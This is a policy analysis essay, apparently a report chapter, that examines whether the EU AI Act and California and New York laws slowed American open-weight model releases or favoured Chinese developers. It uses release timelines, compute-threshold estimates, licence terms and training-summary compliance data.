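The size of the download gap limits how much of it could be explained by flagship models held back by the rules. In March 2026 Chinese models led American ones by 428 million downloads. To account for the whole gap, the missing flagships would have had to add nearly as many downloads, for themselves and for smaller American models, as the Llama family had accumulated since late 2023. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open model published in that period, drew about 25 million.

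## Whether American releases slowed when the rules took effect

American developers published more large open-weight models in the year after the AI Act's duties began than in the year before. Meta, the exception, released no new open model for 16 months, but its pause started four months before the duties applied and ended eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine companies. If the rules contributed to China's lead in 2025, American companies must have acted on them in advance.

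The table lists the main legal dates alongside the best-known American releases and the points when Chinese models took the lead. Sizes include all of a model's weights, active or not.

| Date | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Rule | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold |
| Mid-2024 | US release | Nvidia's Nemotron-4 (340 billion weights) and Google's Gemma 2 (up to 27 billion) |
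| July 2024 | US release | Meta's Llama 3.1 (up to 405 billion) |
| 1 August 2024 | Rule | The AI Act enters into force |
| December 2024 | Chinese lead | DeepSeek V3 passes the best American open model in quality |
| March 2025 | US release | Gemma 3 (up to 27 billion) |
| April 2025 | US release | Llama 4 (109 billion and 400 billion) |
| End of July 2025 | Chinese lead | Chinese open models pass American ones in total downloads |
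| 2 August 2025 | Rule | Duties begin for general-purpose models |
| 5 August 2025 | US release | OpenAI's gpt-oss (up to about 120 billion) |
| August 2025 | US release | xAI's Grok-2, a retired closed model |
| October 2025 | US release | IBM's Granite 4 |
| 1 January 2026 | Rule | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 January 2026 | US release | Arcee AI's Trinity Large (400 billion) |
| March 2026 | US release | Nemotron 3 Super (about 120 billion) |
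| First half of 2026 | US release | Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion) |
| Before August 2026 | US release | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
| 15 July 2026 | US release | Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (975 billion) |
| 2 August 2026 | Rule | The Commission can enforce the duties |
| 10 August 2026 | US release | Meta's Muse Glimmer (30 billion) |
| 15 October 2026 | US release | Meta's Muse Spark Open (816 billion) |
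| 1 January 2027 | Rule | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

### Before and after August 2025

The table lists two American models with more than 100 billion weights in the twelve months before the EU duties began, both of them Llama 4. It lists six in the next twelve months: gpt-oss-120b, Grok-2, Trinity Large, two Nemotron 3 models and Inkling. Trinity Large is easy to miss. Raschka (2026) says in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that he had not come across its developer, the start-up Arcee AI, until then. The Chinese press tally that showed so few large American models in early 2026 also seems to have left it out.

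With only eight models, the increase may be chance. If each had been equally likely to come out in either year, at least six would have come out in the second year about one time in seven. A few lesser-known models could also change the counts. Even so, the counts look very different from a sharp fall in American releases.

American developers also kept releasing smaller models. Google's largest Gemma stayed at around 30 billion weights from 2024 to 2026, with no visible change when the duties began. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* lists new open models in 2025 from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI, and judges that none was as good as the top Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand find that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 did little to increase adoption of Google's models relative to Qwen's growth.

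The heavier EU duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and there are far fewer of these. Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B, both above the threshold, came out in mid-2024. The next American open-weight model known to exceed it was Grok-2, which xAI published about 13 months later. This gap is the best evidence of a slowdown, and it covers the period in which Chinese models took the lead. But the gap opened a year before the duties began and ended in the month they did, which is the opposite of the timing expected if the duties had deterred releases.

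Grok-2 is only a partial counterexample, because xAI had already offered it as a closed model, so it probably has until August 2027 to comply. Inkling is a better one. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, 18 days before the Commission could begin imposing fines. NVIDIA (2026) gives its size as 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active, slightly more than the press figure of 952 billion. According to Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula then gives

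6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

which is just above the threshold. So a start-up gave away a model in the range where critics expect the Act to bite hardest. It could honestly have reported a figure slightly below 10^25, given the 30% margin, although any reinforcement learning would push the true total up.

Inkling's release also suggests that a start-up doesn't have to produce elaborate paperwork to publish a large model. Willison found its model card much shorter than he expected from American labs, and the training-data document shorter still, with "almost nothing of interest in it". This is weak evidence about compliance costs, because the technical file goes to regulators, not to bloggers like Willison. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) warns that the company's later models may not be open.

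### OpenAI missed the deadline by three days

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Releasing it four days earlier would have given the company two more years to comply with the AI Act. If OpenAI had been very worried about the Act, it would probably have released the model earlier.

OpenAI didn't lose much by waiting, though. Training gpt-oss-120b took about a third of 10^25 FLOP, and its Apache 2.0 licence should qualify for the open-source exemption, so OpenAI only has to provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The release is therefore good evidence that these lighter duties did not deter OpenAI, but it isn't evidence about the heavier ones. OpenAI probably chose the date to suit GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

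### Meta comes back

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). Meta published Muse Glimmer eight days later and Muse Spark Open 74 days later, so the threat of fines did not stop its return to open weights.

Muse Glimmer, the smaller of the two, uses Apache 2.0, whereas every earlier open Meta model carried a Llama licence, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). With the new licence, Meta dropped the 700-million-user clause that had disqualified Llama from the AI Act's open-source exemption. It is unclear whether the Act influenced the change. Qwen had long used Apache 2.0 as its normal licence, and Meta needed to win back developers who had got used to it.

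Muse Glimmer scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 21 points above Llama 4 Maverick and 5 above Gemma 4 31B, but 3 below Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B. It also did worse than Qwen at realistic office tasks, with a rating of 953 against 1,141. However, it fits on a single graphics card, or on a well-equipped laptop when compressed to about 18 gigabytes.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active, and can take in up to a million tokens. Mint reports that it runs on two linked Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model fits because its weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, would not fit because it needs about 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each.

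Meta lets developers customise Muse Spark Open's weights and run them on their own hardware, and seven other companies, including Groq and Together AI, offer the model through their APIs. The licence's exact terms make little difference under the AI Act because training the model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP.

AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open rivals leading Chinese open models and sometimes outperforms them. The Intelligence Index gives less support to that claim. It weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Muse Spark 1.2, the closed version that Meta had promised to open, scored 57 in August. Two weeks after Muse Spark Open came out, the French company Mistral announced that its new Large 4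 had the highest score of any Western open-weight model, but acknowledged that Chinese open models ranked higher, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. If Mistral's comparison was up to date, Muse Spark Open was behind both Large 4 and those Chinese models.

The Chinese developer Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, three weeks after Meta's release. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* reports that the model immediately took first place among open models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks. American releases had resumed by late 2026, but America had not regained the lead it lost in December 2024.

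### Did companies act before the rules applied?

That lead was lost seven months before the AI Act imposed any duty on a general-purpose model, and the lead in downloads was lost a few days before, so the duties themselves can't have started either shift. But EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so a company planning a model in 2024 for release in 2025 knew roughly what duties to expect. Supporters of the deterrence claim can reasonably say the damage happened during that planning.

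A fair test would take December 2023 as the date when companies learned of the threshold, and then compare models on either side of it within the same companies. Let *s* be the share of a company's new models whose weights it publishes. The effect of the threshold is then roughly

(change in *s* above 10^25 FLOP) − (change in *s* below 10^25 FLOP)

where both changes run from before December 2023 to after it. If a company simply lost interest in open releases, *s* falls on both sides and the difference is close to zero. If the threshold deterred it, *s* falls mainly for the larger models. Even a clearly negative result would probably overstate the rule's effect, because worries about sales and misuse also weigh most on a company's strongest models.

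A proper before-and-after comparison isn't possible, because every open-weight model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP came out after negotiators had agreed on that figure. That timing partly reflects how quickly training runs were growing, so it doesn't prove that the law had no effect. It does refute the simplest version of the argument, that the agreement was enough to stop such releases.

Llama 3.1 405B is the most important of these models. Training it took nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, yet Meta published the weights in July 2024, seven months after the agreement and about a week before the Act entered into force. Meta had probably committed the chips before December 2023, but it could still have kept the weights private, and the deterrence claim is about that decision.

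Still, Llama 3.1 405B is weaker evidence against a milder version of the claim. The duties were a year away when Meta released it, and Meta would then have two more years to comply. No later release above the threshold would be easier. A company could sensibly have released one large model in 2024 and decided that its successor, due after the deadline, was not worth the trouble.

This milder version also predicts a rush of large open releases before August 2025, while developers could still get two extra years to comply, but there was no rush. Llama 4, the only large American release of that year in the table, was below the threshold, and Behemoth never came out. American developers released more large models after the deadline than before it. For anticipation to explain both facts, companies would need to have feared the Act enough to hold models back, but not enough to release them before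 the deadline, which was the easiest way to postpone its duties.

Open-weight developers had little reason to prepare for the American state laws, since even Inkling used only about a ninth of the compute at which those laws apply to a model.

### Mistral under the same rules

Mistral is a useful comparison because it is less able to avoid the AI Act than any American company. Meta can withhold a model from Europe, as it has done before, but Mistral is based in Paris and many of its customers are in Europe.

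Mistral has still published larger models since the duties began. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, 41 billion of them active, under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* reports that the model was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster would need about 96 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so Mistral could plausibly have crossed the threshold or stayed below it. Mistral published Mistral Small 4 in March 2026, also under Apache 2.0, and later the weights of Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence, as heise's *Mistral AI* reports.

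Mistral Large 4 is larger still, with about a trillion weights. Its model card lists about 52 billion active weights, so training would cross the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't state whether the model counts as one with systemic risk.

Mistral's release of Large 4 gives some idea of how much delay caution adds. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened access through its own API, where it could monitor requests and block malicious ones. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes a second, private API that let leading cybersecurity firms and government authorities test the model's hacking skills more thoroughly before the public release. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, 23 days after opening its API, and it planned to keep training the model during that time anyway. This is close to the staged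 release that the EU's Code of Practice suggests.

Mistral's licence for Large 4 requires anyone who offers the model as a service to others to get a separate commercial licence. That condition rules out the Act's open-source exemption, which matters only if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If so, Mistral accepted extra paperwork to stop cloud companies from reselling its model, which suggests that it cared more about lost sales than about the Act's ordinary duties.

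Mistral published no new open model of Large 2's class for about a year after updating that model in November 2024, so European and American developers both paused while the duties approached. That would fit a common cause such as the Act, but Mistral resumed such releases four months after the duties began.

Mistral also has stronger reasons than an American lab to publish open models. Many of its customers want AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Guillaume Lample, one of its founders, told Journal du Net that some customers had trouble getting access to closed models to defend their systems. His colleague Pierre Stock added that cutting off a model is much harder once copies of its weights are all over the internet. Mistral's releases are therefore good evidence that a company can publish large open models under the Act, but weaker evidence that an American company with less to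 gain would want to.

### What the dates can't settle

Only about half a dozen American companies publish large open-weight models, so one decision by Meta can look like a national trend. Other things also changed around the same time. DeepSeek's R1 had shown in January 2025 how much attention an open model could attract, and the Trump administration endorsed open models that July, less than two weeks before gpt-oss came out. There is no control group, since the AI Act covers anyone who publishes weights openly, so American releases might have risen even faster without it. If the Act stopped one large release a year, the count after August 2025 would have been seven without it instead of six, a difference too small to detect from the totals.

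The 2 August 2027 deadline for older models may provide a cleaner test. Llama 3.1 405B will then be three years old and far behind the best open models, and Meta will have to comply or stop offering it in the EU. Because the model will have little commercial value and pose little new danger, Meta's choice should mostly reflect how burdensome it finds the rules.

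## Whether the rules bind Chinese developers equally

On paper, the AI Act treats Alibaba the same as Meta. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change that rule. A company in Hangzhou that uploads weights to Hugging Face has the same duties as one in California, with the same compute thresholds and the same extra time for models released before August 2025. In practice, Chinese developers have been slower to comply, but a developer's size and its business in Europe seem to matter more than its nationality.

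The Act's duties apply even to models given away for free, as long as they are supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers, as Alibaba does, could hardly deny a commercial purpose.

The open-source exemption covers the duty to appoint an EU representative, so Alibaba can publish a small Qwen model under Apache 2.0 without appointing one. An American developer can do the same. Moonshot probably used more than 10^25 FLOP to train Kimi K3, in which case it needs a representative.

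Chinese developers also have duties under Chinese law. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* lists Chinese regulations on generative AI services, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms, most of which bind service providers rather than users. These rules don't depend on training compute, but a comparison that counts only European and American law makes Chinese developers look less regulated than they are.

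### Publishing everywhere except Europe

A developer can avoid the AI Act's duties by excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines cover the case where a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another non-EU company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission considers that the model reaches the EU market when the product does, and it normally holds the original developer responsible. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products intended for the EU, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider instead.

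The guidelines don't directly address a model whose licence contains such an exclusion but which Europeans can still download from a public website, in breach of that licence. The same reasoning probably applies, because a developer that forbids European use is not offering the model in Europe.

The option to exclude European users limits how much the AI Act can deter developers. In the earlier example, $10 million in legal cost and risk stopped an open release that was otherwise worth $5 million to the company. If European users account for $4 million of that, the company can exclude them, avoid the legal cost and still gain $1 million. A developer worried only about the AI Act should therefore stop publishing in Europe before it stops publishing altogether.

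An open-weight model that excludes Europe can also lose users elsewhere. A Texas start-up that built on such a model and wanted to sell its product in Europe would become the model's provider, and would have to summarise training data it had never seen. Choosing a model without the exclusion would be easier, and that model might well be Chinese.

### What Meta and Tencent excluded

Meta's exclusion is narrower than the one the Commission describes. Its terms for Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) withhold the multimodal models from people who live in the EU and from companies with their main place of business there. The terms exempt end users, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and offer it to Europeans. Because Meta hasn't excluded products intended for the EU, it probably remains the provider when such an app reaches Europe. Meta wrote both clauses before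 the Commission published its guidelines, so it may not have foreseen this.

Meta gives no reason in the terms, but its choice of models suggests that the exclusion had to do with vision rather than the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Meta excluded Europeans from Llama 3.2's vision models, the smaller of which has 11 billion weights, but not from the two text models in the same release. It had also placed no European exclusion on Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold and which a company worried about the threshold would have restricted.

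Meta more likely withheld the models because of images, since it was in dispute with data protection regulators over training on Europeans' public posts. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, also blames data protection law, although he describes Meta's decision as a ban. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research that attributes delays more generally to the same rules.

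Chinese developers have excluded Europe too. In January 2025 Tencent (2025) released its 3D generator, Hunyuan3D 2.0, under a licence that "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". It used the same wording that September for its image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0. Tencent gives no reason in the notice. The AI Act is probably not the only reason, because Britain has no such law, while all three places have strict data protection laws. The first licence was also released more than six months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

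In April 2026, Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 language model with geographical restrictions, which hindered its adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. In July, weeks before the Commission could start imposing fines, Tencent (2026) dropped these restrictions and released the full version under Apache 2.0. Hy3 has 295 billion weights, of which 21 billion are active for each token, so training would reach 10^25 FLOP only after about 79 trillion tokens. If Tencent used fewer, it needed only a copyright policy and a training summary to return to Europe.

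An American company and the Chinese company Tencent both withheld some open models from Europe, probably because of legal risk, but still released the weights elsewhere. Tencent also excluded Britain and South Korea.

### Who signed, and who published a training summary

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, from August 2025, had about two dozen companies, none of them Chinese. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Mistral from France among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission considers that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed, but that position is harder to maintain now that Moonshot's models compete with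 American ones.

Signing is voluntary, so the compulsory training summary is a better test. The developer has to publish it, so outsiders can check.

Cerqueira Da Costa writes that 97% of Chinese open-source and general-purpose models have permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic training data. He gives no source for these numbers, and none is easy to find. He also treats non-disclosure as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source, which doesn't require developers to disclose training data. The figures are therefore not good evidence of how many Chinese developers break the law.

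AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, checked for public summaries model by model. When enforcement began, it found 39, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80, of which eight were Chinese: four from ByteDance, two from MiniMax, and one each from Tencent and DeepSeek.

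AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. The table covers some of the main open-weight developers.

| Developer | Country | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 family | B | C+ |
| Thinking Machines Lab | US | Inkling | C+ | C+ |
| Google | US | Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss | No summary found | No summary found |
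| IBM | US | Granite 4.1 | No summary found | No summary found |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| MiniMax | China | M3 | C+ | C |
| Tencent | China | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen family | Not listed | Not listed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi family | Not listed | Not listed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM family | Not listed | Not listed |

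"Not listed" means that AIAL has neither found a summary from the developer nor included its models among the 46 it lists as lacking one. Most of those 46 are American and none is Chinese, so the list is clearly incomplete and does not show that American developers comply less. AIAL also found that developers often put summaries in obscure places, so some may have gone unnoticed.

Alibaba's absence matters most because its models account for about four-fifths of Chinese open-model downloads. Qwen3 doesn't need a summary until August 2027 because it came out before August 2025, but Alibaba has released many models since then.

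The table also weakens the earlier evidence that the AI Act's lighter duties did not deter OpenAI from releasing gpt-oss. If OpenAI never published the summary, it may have gone ahead with the release partly because it didn't do all of the required paperwork.

Leading American developers were at first as slow as Chinese ones to publish the training data summaries the Act requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, seven months after the duty began. Small open-source teams had published theirs, and four of the five summaries the paper assessed passed.

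A published summary of training data may reveal little. DeepSeek's model card for V4 describes its training data in broad categories, such as public internet information, and promises strict compliance with the law. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek's account of V3 did not distinguish data the company had collected itself from existing datasets. But OpenAI and Anthropic also score poorly for usefulness, with mostly D+ grades.

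### The Commission's first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported them on the 26th. In one set, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. In another, it asked companies that had not published training summaries, or had not answered informal questions, how they comply with copyright rules.

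Both reports put the second group at more than 30 companies. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later put the number at about ten companies for the safety questions and about 20 for those on copyright and data. "More than 30" may therefore be the total for both sets of questions.

The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its information requests. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). She told Reuters that Chinese companies had also received requests, but did not identify them (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). No Chinese developer is publicly known to have notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk.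 This is weak evidence about whether they comply, because developers notify the Commission directly and have no duty to announce it.

The requests may have worked. In early August AIAL could find no summaries from Tencent or DeepSeek, and by December it had found one from each. But AIAL's searches also improved, so the requests may not have been the cause.

A company that doesn't answer faces a second request and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can download an open-weight Chinese model, test it and count its active weights without the developer's help. But it can't read the number of training tokens from the weights, so it depends on the developer for that part of the compute calculation.

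### Who can afford to ignore a fine

The strongest argument that the rules favour Chinese developers is about enforcement. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU has no way to enforce its rules against a developer that has no assets, staff or revenue in Europe and gives its model away. He cites the precedent of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Five European regulators fined it about €100 million in total under data protection law, and it has refused to pay.

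The same rule might give two developers very different incentives to comply. As a rough calculation, suppose each thinks it has a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine. For a company with $100 billion in sales, the expected cost is $30 million, ten times the yearly pay of the ten evaluation specialists assumed earlier, so complying is cheaper. A start-up with sales below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million, so its expected cost is €150,000, or close to zero if it has no assets in Europe that could be seized.

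In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered a block on its app. DeepSeek has since published a training summary for V4, although AIAL gave the summary one of the lowest grades on its list.

European regulators can reach Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Alibaba runs the shopping site AliExpress in Europe and sells cloud computing from a data centre in Frankfurt. Its yearly sales are well over $100 billion, so it could face a fine of more than $3 billion. Cerqueira Da Costa is therefore wrong to count Qwen, alongside DeepSeek and Kimi, among the models "entirely beyond the reach of the EU". ByteDance also has a large European business in TikTok. The enforcement gap can't explain most Chinese downloads, because most of them are of Alibaba's models.

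The gap is more plausible for Moonshot and Z.ai, whose large models compete with the best American open ones. Meta has to take the AI Act's heavier duties seriously when it publishes Muse Spark Open, while Moonshot might decide it can ignore them for Kimi K3. But an American start-up with no European office is in nearly the same position as Moonshot. Thinking Machines Lab, whose Inkling probably falls just above the threshold, still published a summary that AIAL graded higher than Meta's.

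Politics could also protect American companies. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission may hesitate to fine another American company.

The AI Office also has few people to enforce the rules. Its regulation and compliance team has 34 staff and its AI safety team 38, and the Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would mean more scrutiny of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than of most Chinese labs. Since those three sell closed flagship models, it would add little to the burden on American open-weight models.

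Differences in enforcement cannot explain China's gains in 2025, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. It has not announced a fine against any model developer since it gained that power. If these differences matter, the effect should appear in releases from late 2026 onwards.

### Whether European customers will insist

European buyers might enforce the rules where regulators can't, by refusing models whose developers don't comply. Tencent is the best example of a developer exposed to this pressure. It now sells access to Hy3 through its cloud service and regional partners, including one in South Korea, a country its earlier licences excluded. Most Chinese developers publish weights to attract paying customers, so they have more to lose in Europe than Cerqueira Da Costa allows.

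There is less sign of pressure on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that publishers there who mention the law usually do so in a couple of sentences that claim compliance, state a risk category or pass responsibility to the user. They rarely explain how they comply. Some may assume that the open-source exemption covers anything on the site, which it doesn't. If many customers asked for proof, publishers would probably offer more. But large buyers may get assurances privately, and hobbyists publish much of what is on Hugging Face.

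A company that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. A European firm that depends on Qwen has little reason to complain, since it might lose the model if it succeeds. Copyright holders have more reason to complain. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission won't audit the content of training data but can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

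### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used, regardless of where it is based, so it can cover a Chinese company whose model is available to Californians. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A foreign developer that publishes weights for anyone to download could meet that test. If the company had no American assets, collecting a penalty would be as hard as in Europe. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, however, so it would find a judgment hard to ignore.

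So far this hardly matters, because no open-weight model from either country is known to have crossed 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 is the most likely to have come close. If it has the same proportion of active weights as DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 108 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Even then, unless Moonshot and its affiliates had annual revenue above $500 million, California would require only the shorter release report and notice of safety incidents, as it would from an American start-up.
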